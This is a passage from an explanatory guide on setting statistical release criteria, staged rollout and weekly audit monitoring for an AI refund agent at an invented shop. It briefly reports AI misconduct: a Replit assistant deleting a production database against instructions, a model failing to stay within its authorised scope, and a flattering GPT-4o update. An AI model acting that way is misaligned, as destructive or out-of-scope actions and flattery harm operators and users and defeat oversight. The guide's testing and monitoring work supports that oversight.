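| Wrongful refusals | Below 5% of decisions | At most 12 in 400 random decisions | The agent may pay refunds but hands over every refusal |
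| Payments to a wrong account | Below 1 in 1,000 requests | None in 2,995 requests | The agent loses the payment tool |

The criteria apply to one version of the agent. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that measured results support claims only about the exact configuration tested, including the prompt, the policy and the tools, so the shop should record all of these with the result.

Every extra criterion also gives a good agent another chance to fail by bad luck. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of three unrelated tests, it passes all three only 51% of the time. The shop should include only criteria it would act on, and use samples large enough that a good agent will probably pass.

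### An absolute limit

An absolute limit suits errors that the shop wouldn't accept from anyone, no matter how often its staff make them. Suppose the shop decides that wrongful refusals must stay below 5% of decisions. If it checked a sample of 400 decisions and passed any agent with 20 wrongful refusals (5%) or fewer, an agent whose true rate is exactly 5% would pass more than half the time.

The stricter rule in the first table allows at most 12 wrongful refusals in 400. At 12, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is just below 5%. The limit is one-sided because the only concern is that the agent may be worse than it looks.

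| True rate of wrongful refusals | Chance of passing with at most 20 in 400 | Chance of passing with at most 12 in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99% | 94% |
| 3% | 99% | 58% |
| 4% | 87% | 19% |
| 5% | 56% | 4% |
| 7% | 7% | under 1% |

The invented agent's true rate is 4%, which meets the limit, but it would pass the stricter test only about one time in five because a sample of 400 is too small to tell 4% from 5% reliably. The shop would have to grade about 2,700 decisions to give this agent an 80% chance of passing.

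### As good as the staff

Where people already do the job, their performance is the obvious baseline. Suppose a shop's staff are right in 92% of cases, judged by the same graders and written standard as the agent, and the graders don't know who made each decision. The shop would accept a slightly less accurate agent because it answers at once and costs less. The shop sets the largest acceptable shortfall, called the margin, at 3 percentage points.

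An ordinary significance test doesn't answer the shop's question. With 50 cases each, an agent that is right in only 82% of cases would show no significant difference from staff about two times in three, simply because the sample is small. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the agent is at least 3 points worse, and requires evidence against that assumption. The agent passes if the lower limit of the difference is above −3 points:

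lower limit = (pₐ − pₛ) − 1.645 × √( pₐ(1 − pₐ)/n + pₛ(1 − pₛ)/n )

Here pₐ and pₛ are the shares of decisions that the agent and the staff get right, and n is the number of cases for each. The factor 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 5% level, where an agent exactly 3 percentage points worse than the staff has a 5% chance of passing.

The shop also has to choose the test's power, which is the chance that an acceptable agent passes. For 80% power when agent and staff are equally good, the number of cases for each is

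n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,010

where 0.842 is the value for 80% power. The table applies the test to three versions of the agent, assuming staff score 92% in the same test.

| Agent's score | Difference from staff | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −2 points | −4.1 points | Fails |
| 92% | 0 points | −2.0 points | Passes |
| 95% | +3 points | +1.2 points | Passes |

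The lower limit for the version at 95% is above zero, which is evidence that it is better than the staff. This is more than the test required.

The version at 90% fails, even though its 2-point shortfall is within the 3-point margin, because 1,010 cases are too few to rule out a true shortfall of more than 3 points. This doesn't show that the version is unacceptable. If its true rate is 90%, it would need about 10,100 cases for an 80% chance of passing. The shop would probably do better to improve the agent than to grade that many decisions.

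Giving the agent and the staff the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Suppose each is wrong in 8% of cases, and both are wrong in 3%. Then exactly one of them is wrong in 10% of cases, and about 690 shared cases give the same statistical power as two separate sets of 1,010. The formula for the lower limit then has to use the difference between the agent's result and the staff's result on each case.

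The shop should be able to name a benefit that justifies the margin, since 3 points means 60 more wrong decisions in a week of 2,000 requests. It should also compare every new version with the original staff baseline. If it compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a 3-point drop each time, four releases could lose a total of 12 points and all still pass.

### What a wrong decision costs

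Matching the staff makes sense as a target when the agent replaces them entirely. If the agent can hand over individual requests, the shop can ask of each one whether the agent should decide it alone. The average wrong decision costs the shop $38 in money and lost business. Suppose sorting it out takes another $22 of staff time, for a total of $60, and handing a request to a person costs $6. If the agent's chance of error is p, it should act alone only when

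p × $60 < $6

so p has to be below 10%.

The invented agent gets exactly 10% of its decisions wrong. If it decides all 2,000 requests in a week, its 200 errors cost $12,000 at $60 each. Handing over every request costs the same, at $6 each. The agent can save money only if the shop can identify the requests it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose it gets 3% of 1,600 routine requests wrong and 38% of the other 400. If it decides only the routine ones, its 48 errors cost $2,880 and the 400 hand-overs cost $2,400, for a total of $5,280.

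The agent can apply the 10% rule itself if its stated confidence is well calibrated. Otherwise the shop has to sort requests by something it can observe, such as the amount or the reason for the return.

The calculation so far assumes that staff always decide correctly. If they decide 8% of their requests wrongly, a hand-over costs $6 + 0.08 × $60 = $10.80, and the agent should act alone up to an 18% chance of error. The threshold also depends on the kind of decision. A wrongful refusal costs $50 plus the $22, so with a $6 hand-over the agent should refuse a customer only if its chance of error is below 8.3%. An undue refund costs $30 plus the $22, which puts the threshold for paying at 11.5%.

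These costs include only the shop's losses. A wrongful refusal that costs a customer $150 may cost the shop only $50 in lost business, and a rule based on the shop's losses leaves out the other $100. This is a good reason to keep an absolute limit on wrongful refusals even when the cost calculation favours the agent.

### Errors too rare to measure

Severe errors need their own criterion, because a few of them hardly change an average. Suppose the shop wants evidence that the agent pays the wrong account in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. It needs about 2,995 requests without a wrong payment, found by solving 0.999^n = 0.05 for n, as in the calculation for clean traces. If the rule allows one wrong payment, the shop needs about 4,740 requests.

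A good agent can fail this test. One that pays the wrong account once in 10,000 requests, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26% chance of doing so during the test. An agent that passes may also still make many wrong payments. The shop receives about 104,000 requests a year, so an agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would send about 100 payments to strangers. To support a limit of one wrong payment a year, the test would need more than 310,000 requests without one, or about three years of traffic.

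Engineers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that was allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

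Fixing faults and extrapolating the trend doesn't help either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. The expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures get fixed first, so each later fix removes a smaller share of the failures.

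A refund agent is easier to test than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can support claims of extreme reliability for a slow system if it runs much faster in tests than in use. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They warn that slow systems usually need longer for each input, and that someone has to check each answer. The shop can run many copies of its agent at once, and a program can check the account on every payment. At $0.40 a run, 2,995 runs cost about $1,200.

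Even so, a clean test supports only a modest prediction. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer with no other evidence should expect after a period t₀ without failures. The chance of a further period t without failures is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. The 2,995 test requests equal a week and a half of the shop's traffic, so after a clean test there is an even chance of a wrong payment in the next week and a half. This is consistent with the 95% limit, because a true rate of 1 in 1,500 is well below 1 in 1,000 but would still produce about two wrong payments in 2,995 requests.

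A supplier's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If n earlier products all met a standard, and an observer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini calculate a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. That is 86% after five successes, and it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. A short test adds little evidence of extreme reliability, so an observer who is confident of it afterwards must have been almost as confident beforehand.

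Computing has since become much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test environment and the program that checks the answers are trustworthy. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. For the shop, 310,000 simulated conversations might be affordable, but they would be weak evidence about real payments if the test copy of the payment tool differed from the live one.

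### Limiting the harm instead

When testing can't show that an error is rare enough, the shop can make the error impossible by limiting what the agent's tools can do. A payment tool that can send money only to the card used for the order prevents the agent from paying any other account. Similarly, the database tool can be limited to the logged-in customer's orders. Telling the agent never to pay another account isn't enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant made by Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

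The shop still has to test these tools, but they are far simpler than the agent. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts. In 1993, British nuclear industry guidelines didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate safety mechanisms.

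Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the correct combined rate only if they fail independently. If the agent picks a wrong account in 1 request in 1,000 and a check independently misses 1 wrong account in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Pan, Hong and Xie cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model also tended to fail together. A second agent is therefore a doubtful check on the first. A program that compares account numbers is a better check, though it will also approve a wrong payment if the order record contains the wrong card.

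The shop can require a clerk's approval for decisions that can't be reduced to a fixed rule. The clerk is then part of the system, so the test should include the clerk too. If the shop mixes in proposals it knows are wrong, catching fourteen in a row is enough to support a catch rate above 80%, because a clerk who catches exactly 80% would do that only 4% of the time. If the agent proposes a severe error once in 1,000 requests and the clerk catches 80% of those errors, one still gets through in every 5,000 requests on average.

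The shop can also narrow the agent's duties, for example to unused items that cost less than $50. This caps the loss from each undue refund and leaves fewer kinds of request for the test to cover. Staff then keep more of the work, so the shop has to check that the remaining savings still justify the agent. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that organisations deliberately gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable. Teams they interviewed also described releasing agents to their own employees first, where errors do less harm.

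### Why the criteria come before the test

The version of the agent that was right in 90% of cases failed because its lower limit was −4.1 points and the margin was 3 points. It would have passed with a margin of 5 points. Anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the result can therefore decide whether the agent passes, perhaps without noticing. The person responsible for refunds should sign and date the criteria before the test begins.

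Repeated attempts can defeat even a fixed criterion. Suppose the shop tests ten versions of the agent, all unfit for release, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

The shop may then release the lucky version and believe that its 95% standard protected it. To keep the overall chance of a false pass near 5%, it can allow each of the ten attempts only a 0.5% chance, but comparing the agent with staff then takes about 1,910 cases each instead of 1,010. With this method, the shop has to count every attempt, including any it abandoned halfway.

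Picking the best of several versions also inflates the winner's score. If ten versions each handle 90% of cases correctly and the shop tests each on its own random sample of 400, the highest score will average about 92.3%. The winner will seem to match the staff, although it is no better than the other nine. On a fresh sample, its expected score would be 90%.

Using one set of cases for every attempt creates a different bias. After each failure, developers read the traces and fix what went wrong, so the agent gradually becomes good at those particular cases. As with the written standard, the remedy is to learn from one set and measure on another, which someone outside the team keeps sealed until the acceptance test. If the agent fails, developers can study the sealed set, but the next attempt then needs new cases. The shop receives 2,000 requests a week, which supplies plenty of new cases,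 but grading 1,010 decisions takes about 84 hours.

NIST applies the same principle on a larger scale. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a service that tests volunteers' models in a closed environment, on data the models haven't seen. NIST (2026) says this setup keeps the evaluation data out of any model's training. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

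### Stopping a test early

Checking the results partway through is another way of making several attempts. Suppose the shop plans a test with a 5% chance of a false pass, but looks at the results halfway and stops if the agent is already passing. The chance of a false pass rises to about 8%, and each additional check raises it further.

The shop can look after every decision if it uses a rule designed for that. Abraham Wald developed one in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose an error rate of 5% is good, one of 10% is unacceptable, and the shop wants at most about a 5% chance of a wrong verdict in either case. After each graded decision, it compares how probable the results so far would be at the two rates. A wrong decision is twice as probable at 10% as at 5%, while a right one is slightly less probable (0.90 against 0.95). The test ends when the evidence favours one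 rate by 19 to 1, which is 0.95/0.05. With k wrong decisions among n, the rule becomes

accept when n ≥ 54.5 + 13.8k

reject when n ≤ 13.8k − 54.5

An agent with no errors passes after 55 decisions, and each error adds about 14 to the number it needs. An agent that makes five errors in its first 14 decisions is rejected. On average, the test takes about 160 decisions for an agent with a 5% error rate and 130 for one with a 10% rate, compared with 290 for a fixed sample with the same protection. The shop has to grade decisions in random order, because if it starts with the simplest requests, the agent may pass before the shop grades a hard one.

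### Legal requirements and official guidance

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to set test thresholds in advance. Under paragraph 8 of Article 9, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose before putting them on the market or into service. The paragraph doesn't set any figures, so developers have to choose and defend their own.

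This duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, and lists risk management among the delayed duties. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that decides on loans or job applications could well be.

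US guidance lets organisations choose their own tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for many kinds of AI, including agents. Pan, Hong and Xie summarise its four stages as stating the objectives, building an evaluation for the particular setting, applying the measurements and questioning the resulting evidence. NIST published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October, so the final version may differ.

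A second NIST draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST cautions that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", though they may be useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The shop would still have to choose its own margin for refund errors if it followed either draft.

### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

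OpenAI blocked the release because of this failure, which is the same kind a refund agent commits when it pays $350 without approval. In April 2025, OpenAI had released the flattering update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had doubts. The later decision was more cautious, which is an improvement, but this is only a rough comparison because the tests concerned different faults and Reuters got the news about GPT-6.1 Astra from another newspaper.

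"Reliably" also leaves the criterion unspecified. A model that goes outside its scope once in 10,000 runs and one that does so once in ten could both fit the description. An outsider would need the number of runs, the number of breaches, and the limit OpenAI set before seeing those numbers to judge whether OpenAI was strict or merely avoided an obvious mistake.

### Whether a pass gives false assurance

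Some critics think thresholds can make people less careful. Larry Marks, a governance consultant, warns that people can complete an evaluation without understanding it, and that leaders may turn NIST's framework into one more checklist. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

Safety engineering gives this worry some support. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses often prove wrong when they claim that accidents are as improbable as regulators require. He doesn't attribute this to bad faith, and an honest team can calculate everything correctly but still test under the wrong conditions.

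This could happen to an agent tested on simulated customers. In the comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, a team that required 75% success would have passed the agent after testing it with the easiest simulator and failed it after testing it with people. More simulated conversations would only have made the team surer of the wrong answer. If the shop thinks there is a one in ten chance that its test cases misrepresent its customers, it can't justify more than about 90% confidence in the result, however many cases it adds from the same source.

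Engineers have drawn opposite conclusions from such doubts. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that some colleagues had rejected numerical reliability targets for software because they thought the targets invited self-delusion. Others had defended certifying aircraft software without proof that it met a target of one failure in a billion hours, because such proof was impossible. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. They saw an advantage in stating a claim as a probability, because doing so can reveal how little confidence the evidence supports.

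Their answer seems right for agents too. Dropping the threshold wouldn't improve a poor test, and the release decision would rest on the same results plus the developers' hopes. A threshold at least makes it possible for the agent to fail. Failures may also be more trustworthy than passes, because most simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones, and an agent that can't satisfy them is unlikely to do better with people.

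The objection is a reason not to treat a pass as permission for everything. The hypothetical shop could let an agent that passes handle only the kinds of request in the test, and keep the $200 limit built into the payment tool.

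## Releasing the agent in stages and rechecking it

Suppose the version of the refund agent that gets 95% of its decisions right has passed the acceptance test. The test used a copy of the shop's systems and simulated customers, so the shop still doesn't know how the agent will do with real ones. It can find out by giving the agent more influence over real requests at each step. The limits in the last column are invented, and the shop should set its own before it starts.

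| Step | What it can newly show | What it still hides | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | How the agent decides today's real requests | How customers respond to the agent | An attempted severe error, or an error rate more than 3 points above the staff's |
| Staff approve each suggestion | How customers answer the agent's questions | Errors that staff overlook | A severe error, or staff missing more than a fifth of planted errors |
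| The agent decides a tenth of requests | How its customers fare compared with the staff's | Rare errors, slow changes and the strain of full volume | A severe error, or clearly more customers writing in again |
| Wider release | How the agent copes with full volume | What staff would have done, unless they keep some requests | An alarm from the weekly audit |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar order for systems that learn by trial and error. It adds that the team should test its monitoring and its rollback (returning to the previous version) before full release.

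### Shadow running

During shadow running, clerks decide each request as usual, and a program records what the agent would have done. The agent needs a dummy payment tool, or the shop will refund some customers twice. The agent also has to handle each request at the same time as the clerk, because an hour later the order record may already show the clerk's refund.

Real requests expose problems that nobody put in the test. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on agents in small and medium-sized companies, lists missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless hand-overs and corrections that staff have been making unnoticed. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow running with isolated tests of upgrades to embodied agents, which control a physical or simulated body. In an average repetition, shadow running revealed 17 departures from policy that the isolated tests had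 missed and 8 cases of unstable retrying, a fault the isolated tests never detected. The numbers may not apply to customer service, but a refund agent also has to retry when a database is slow.

The simplest measure is how often the agent agrees with the clerk, but the clerk may be wrong. Suppose staff are right in 92% of cases and the agent in 95%, their errors are unrelated, and the only options are to refund or refuse. They then disagree in

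0.92 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.95 = 12.2% of cases

and the agent is right in 62% of those disagreements. A shop that blamed the agent for every disagreement would put its error rate at 12.2% instead of 5%. Someone who doesn't know which decision is the agent's should grade them instead. Grading the disagreements, about 244 a week, is enough to show whether the agent or the staff make fewer errors. To estimate the agent's own error rate, the shop also needs a random sample of the cases where the two agree, since both may be wrong.

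Shadow running can't show how customers would respond to the agent, because they never see its messages. Suppose the agent would ask for a photo, but the clerk asks when the lamp arrived. Nobody learns whether the customer would have sent a photo or given up. The agent then makes its final decision using the information the clerk collected, so it can look good even if its own questions were poor.

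### Suggestions that staff approve

In the next step, the agent drafts messages and decisions, and a clerk approves or corrects each one before it takes effect. Customers now answer the agent's questions. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes this step at T-Tech. The company recorded its support staff at work, typically for a week, and trained a model on the records. The model could open screens by itself, but staff had to approve anything that affected a customer, such as sending a message or closing a chat.

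Over one week, staff accepted 92% of the model's suggestions to transfer a chat and 85% of those to close one, but only 51% of its draft messages. To find out why, the researchers divided 9,370 rejected suggestions into seven groups and had people review 100 from each. They estimate that 43% of the rejected suggestions were wrong and 37% were acceptable. In the acceptable cases, staff often just wanted softer wording or made an optional check.

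The approval rate can therefore make an agent look worse than it is, while automation bias makes it look better. The shop can't assume the two effects cancel out. It can ask clerks to record whether they rejected a suggestion because it was wrong or only because they didn't like it, and it can plant known errors to measure how many the clerks catch.

### A small share of live requests

The agent then decides some requests alone, which engineers call a canary release. This limits the damage if the agent turns out worse than expected. If its error rate is really 10%, it makes 10 more errors a week than planned when it handles a tenth of the shop's requests, and 100 more when it handles all of them.

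If the shop gave the agent only easy requests, it couldn't fairly compare the agent's results with the staff's. It should assign customers at random, so that the two groups differ only by chance. A holiday rush then affects both groups alike, whereas it could distort a comparison between December and January. Assigning customers is better than assigning individual requests, because a customer whom the agent refuses may try again and reach a clerk, and the second attempt would then count towards the staff's results.

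Suppose a tenth of customers go to the agent for four weeks, which gives it 800 requests and leaves 7,200 for staff. Within two weeks, 9% of the agent's requests and 6% of the staff's lead to another message about the same problem. The standard error of the difference is

√( 0.09 × 0.91 / 800 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 7,200 ) = 1.05 percentage points

so the 95% interval for the 3-point difference runs from about 1 to 5 points. The agent probably does cause more repeat messages. An even split would narrow the interval to about 2 to 4 points, but it would expose five times as many customers to the agent.

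Repeat messages don't show whether decisions were right, and an agent that refunded everyone would get very few repeat messages. The shop should also grade a random sample of decisions from both groups, without telling graders who made them.

A trial on a small share of requests also misses problems that appear at full volume. If the agent handles one request in ten during the trial and hands a fifth of those to staff, they receive 40 a week. At the same rate, they will receive 400 a week after full release. Customers may also change their behaviour then, because someone who finds out that the agent accepts old photos can rely on reaching it only once it handles every request.

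*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a canary release needs an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to apply it. The agent also shouldn't change during the trial, because the version being observed would no longer be the one that passed the test. The shop should record the version, the number of requests and the reason for any rollback. A rollback affects only future decisions, so the shop still has to find and compensate customers the agent wrongly refused.

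*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes moving all traffic to a new version if its results "hold or improve" during the trial. With 800 requests, results can seem to hold even if the new version is somewhat worse, so this rule needs a margin and a required strength of evidence, as in the acceptance test.

### What companies have measured

T-Tech later let its system act alone when a second model gave the suggested action a high enough probability of being acceptable, and staff handled the other cases. Borovkov and colleagues report three experiments with randomly assigned customers.

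| Comparison | Customers per group | Staff time per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only, then selective automation | 15,500 | 227 to 139 seconds |
| Older scripted chatbot, then selective automation | 77,000 | 125 to 105 seconds |
| Staff confirm the end of each chat, then no confirmation | 17,000 | 188 to 150 seconds |

The saving in the first comparison is 39%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 42%. For the third, the paper reports a saving of 25%, but its averages give 20%.

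Trained evaluators scored the quality of random chats from 0 to 100 without knowing how each chat had been handled. T-Tech drew 400 chats a day for each category of work. Assuming a standard deviation of 30 points, the average score has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 30 / √400, or about 3 points. The researchers found no significant difference in quality, but they don't report a confidence interval, so readers can't tell how large a decline the experiments could have missed.

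The system completed 45% of sessions without staff. This figure includes sessions where the customer stopped replying, and some of those customers may have given up.

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, tested new agents on simulated customers before trying them on real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports two live experiments at the bank. A new card management agent raised the self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person, by 4.9 percentage points (interval 4.1 to 5.7). Its satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, rose by 36.7 points (interval 32.8 to 40.6).

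The bank then replaced the model behind this agent with an open-weight one. Self-service rose by another 8.8 points, while satisfaction showed no significant change (interval from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 1.6). Neither measure shows whether the agent followed the bank's rules, since a customer can leave satisfied with a wrong answer.

The simulations helped the bank choose what to try, but they couldn't replace the live experiments. Real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of conversations, compared with 22% for simulated customers. The simulator also used imitations of the tools that change records, so it couldn't reveal faults in the systems behind the real tools. Alcobaça and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between simulated and live scores, but they based it on only four versions of an earlier agent. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

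Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, notes that most published results come from vendors or the companies using the agents, and advises some scepticism. That scepticism applies to the T-Tech and Nubank results. Random assignment makes their evidence stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but companies still choose which experiments to publish.

### A staged release with doctors

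In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Healthesystems, doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, there is a monthly review. According to the company's account in Fortune (2026), however, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then a random 10%.

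The difference between the two accounts matters for rare errors. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be about 1.2%. That limit would apply to each category under the company's account, but only to all categories combined under the other account.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor didn't approve a renewal, a second reviewed it with more information. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

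The 97% is higher partly because a renewal had two chances to be approved. Both figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, who saw the agent's recommendation, and neither measures how often the agent was right not to recommend renewal. The sample was also small. Utah has started an independent review, which should provide better evidence if its doctors decide each case before seeing the agent's answer.

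### The weekly audit sample

After full release, the invented shop grades an audit sample of 100 decisions a week. A program draws them at random from all 2,000 of that week's decisions, including hand-overs and requests that looked easy. At five minutes each, grading takes about eight hours.

The accepted version errs in 5% of cases, so the sample contains five errors on average. Suppose the shop raises an alarm at 10 or more. If the true error rate is p, the chance of an alarm in a given week is

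P(10 or more errors) = 1 − sum from k = 0 to 9 of [C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)]

The chance of an alarm in any given week is 2.8% when the error rate p is 5% and 55% when it is 10%. At 5%, the shop can expect a false alarm about every 35 weeks. If the error rate doubles to 10%, there is a 9% chance that three weeks pass without an alarm, and the agent makes about 300 extra errors in that time.

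The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Decisions graded per week | Alarm | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to notice 7% | Average weeks to notice 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 errors in a week | 35 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 11 errors in a week | 87 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 100 | Running total of 5 | 114 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 17 errors in a week | 42 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 29 errors in a week | 33 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

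Larger samples help most in detecting small changes. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7%, the agent makes 40 more wrong decisions a week. The shop would notice this after about two weeks if it graded 400 decisions a week, but after about six weeks if it graded 100. Grading 400 decisions takes 33 hours a week.

The running total, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart, gains some of this benefit without extra grading. Each week the shop adds that week's errors to the total and subtracts 7, which is between the 5 errors it expects and the 10 it fears. If the total falls below zero, the shop resets it to zero. Weeks with 9, 8 and 9 errors bring the total to 2, 3 and 5, which triggers an alarm although no single week had 10 errors. Compared with an alarm at 11 errors, the running total gives fewer false alarms and detects both increases sooner.

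After an alarm, the shop can look more closely by putting the agent back under staff approval and grading 300 fresh decisions from the same period. It should find about 15 errors if the error rate is still 5% and about 30 if it has doubled. Severe errors are too rare for this sample to catch reliably, so programs should check every payment, and a single severe error should trigger a response.

### Drift

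Drift is a gradual or sudden change that makes old results a poor guide to current performance. The requests may change, for example when disputes become more common after Christmas. The right answer may change when the shop shortens its time limit for returns. The agent may change if a supplier updates the model or a database starts returning dates in another format.

As Pan, Hong and Xie argue, test results apply only to the configuration and conditions tested, so any of these changes can make them out of date. A score of 95% under the old time limit doesn't show that the agent will apply the new one correctly. Each trace should record the versions of the model, instructions, tools and policy, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends. Otherwise the shop may not be able to connect a rise in errors to the change that caused it.

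A program can detect some signs of drift without grading, by tracking the mix of requests or how often the agent uses each tool. If the agent used to read the order history in 95% of runs and now does so in 70%, someone should investigate. But the agent may have found a better way to do the task, and errors can also rise without any change in tool use, so these signals can't replace the audit sample.

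After full release, the shop can also keep sending a random 5% of customers to staff. If the error rates of both staff and agent rise, the requests have probably become harder. If only the agent's rises, the cause is more likely the agent or its tools. With about 100 staff decisions a week, the shop would need several weeks of results to tell these cases apart.

### What to retest after a change

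Pan, Hong and Xie recommend documenting every change and retesting the parts it affects. With a language model, it is hard to know which parts those are. A new sentence about gift cards might also make the agent stricter about lamps. The shop could use these rules:

| Change | What the shop repeats |
|---|---|
| New model, or new instructions that could affect decisions | The full acceptance test on fresh cases, then the staged release |
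| New refund policy | New reference decisions, then the same full test and staged release |
| New tool or higher payment limit | The full test, with extra cases for the new powers and severe errors |
| New kind of request, with the agent otherwise unchanged | A test of that kind, while staff handle such requests |
| Repair to a tool that should leave its results unchanged | All past failures and checks of the tool, then a larger audit for two weeks |

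A full test that compares the agent with staff takes about 84 hours of grading for the agent's decisions alone, so a shop that edits the agent's instructions every week can't realistically run one after each edit. It can collect changes and release them together once a month or quarter. If the combined version fails, the shop has to test the changes separately to find the cause. An urgent fix for a severe error shouldn't wait, but the shop can have staff approve the repaired agent's decisions until it passes the full test.

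T-Tech limits the effect of drift by dividing its work into categories, each with its own models and warning limits. When a category crosses a limit, the system goes back to making suggestions in that category instead of acting alone. The company then uses staff corrections to retrain the models and resets the confidence threshold before restoring automation. Staff continue to approve work in rare categories, which have too few examples. Borovkov and colleagues warn that performance on rare work can decline without changing the overall figures much.

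### Turning failures into test cases

If the audit finds that the agent refunded a gift-card purchase to a credit card, the shop should first correct the payment and search past decisions for the same error. It should then save the customer's messages and the records as they stood at the time, write the reference decision, and add the case to its set of past failures. The shop can also test a repair on a few reworded versions of the case to see whether it works beyond the original wording.

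To find out whether the error has become rarer, the shop needs to check new live decisions. If the error used to occur in 2% of decisions, finding none in about 150 randomly chosen new ones would be evidence that the rate has fallen.

Reporting a failure, analysing it and checking the repair form a cycle that reliability engineers call FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). The shop should compare error rates instead of counts, as Pan, Hong and Xie do in their comparison of self-driving cars. If gift-card errors fall from ten in March to five in April, but requests fall from 500 to 100, the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%.

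### Costs and incentives

The practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted described obstacles to this kind of monitoring besides scattered logs and a shortage of known right answers. Long agent tasks cost more to check, and experts who can judge the results are hard to hire. Some suppliers won't build monitoring that customers don't want to pay for, and companies have little incentive to report their failures. Participants also disagreed about, or didn't know, how often to re-evaluate a system and what should trigger a re-evaluation. The study collected views and published research, so it doesn't show how common each obstacle is.

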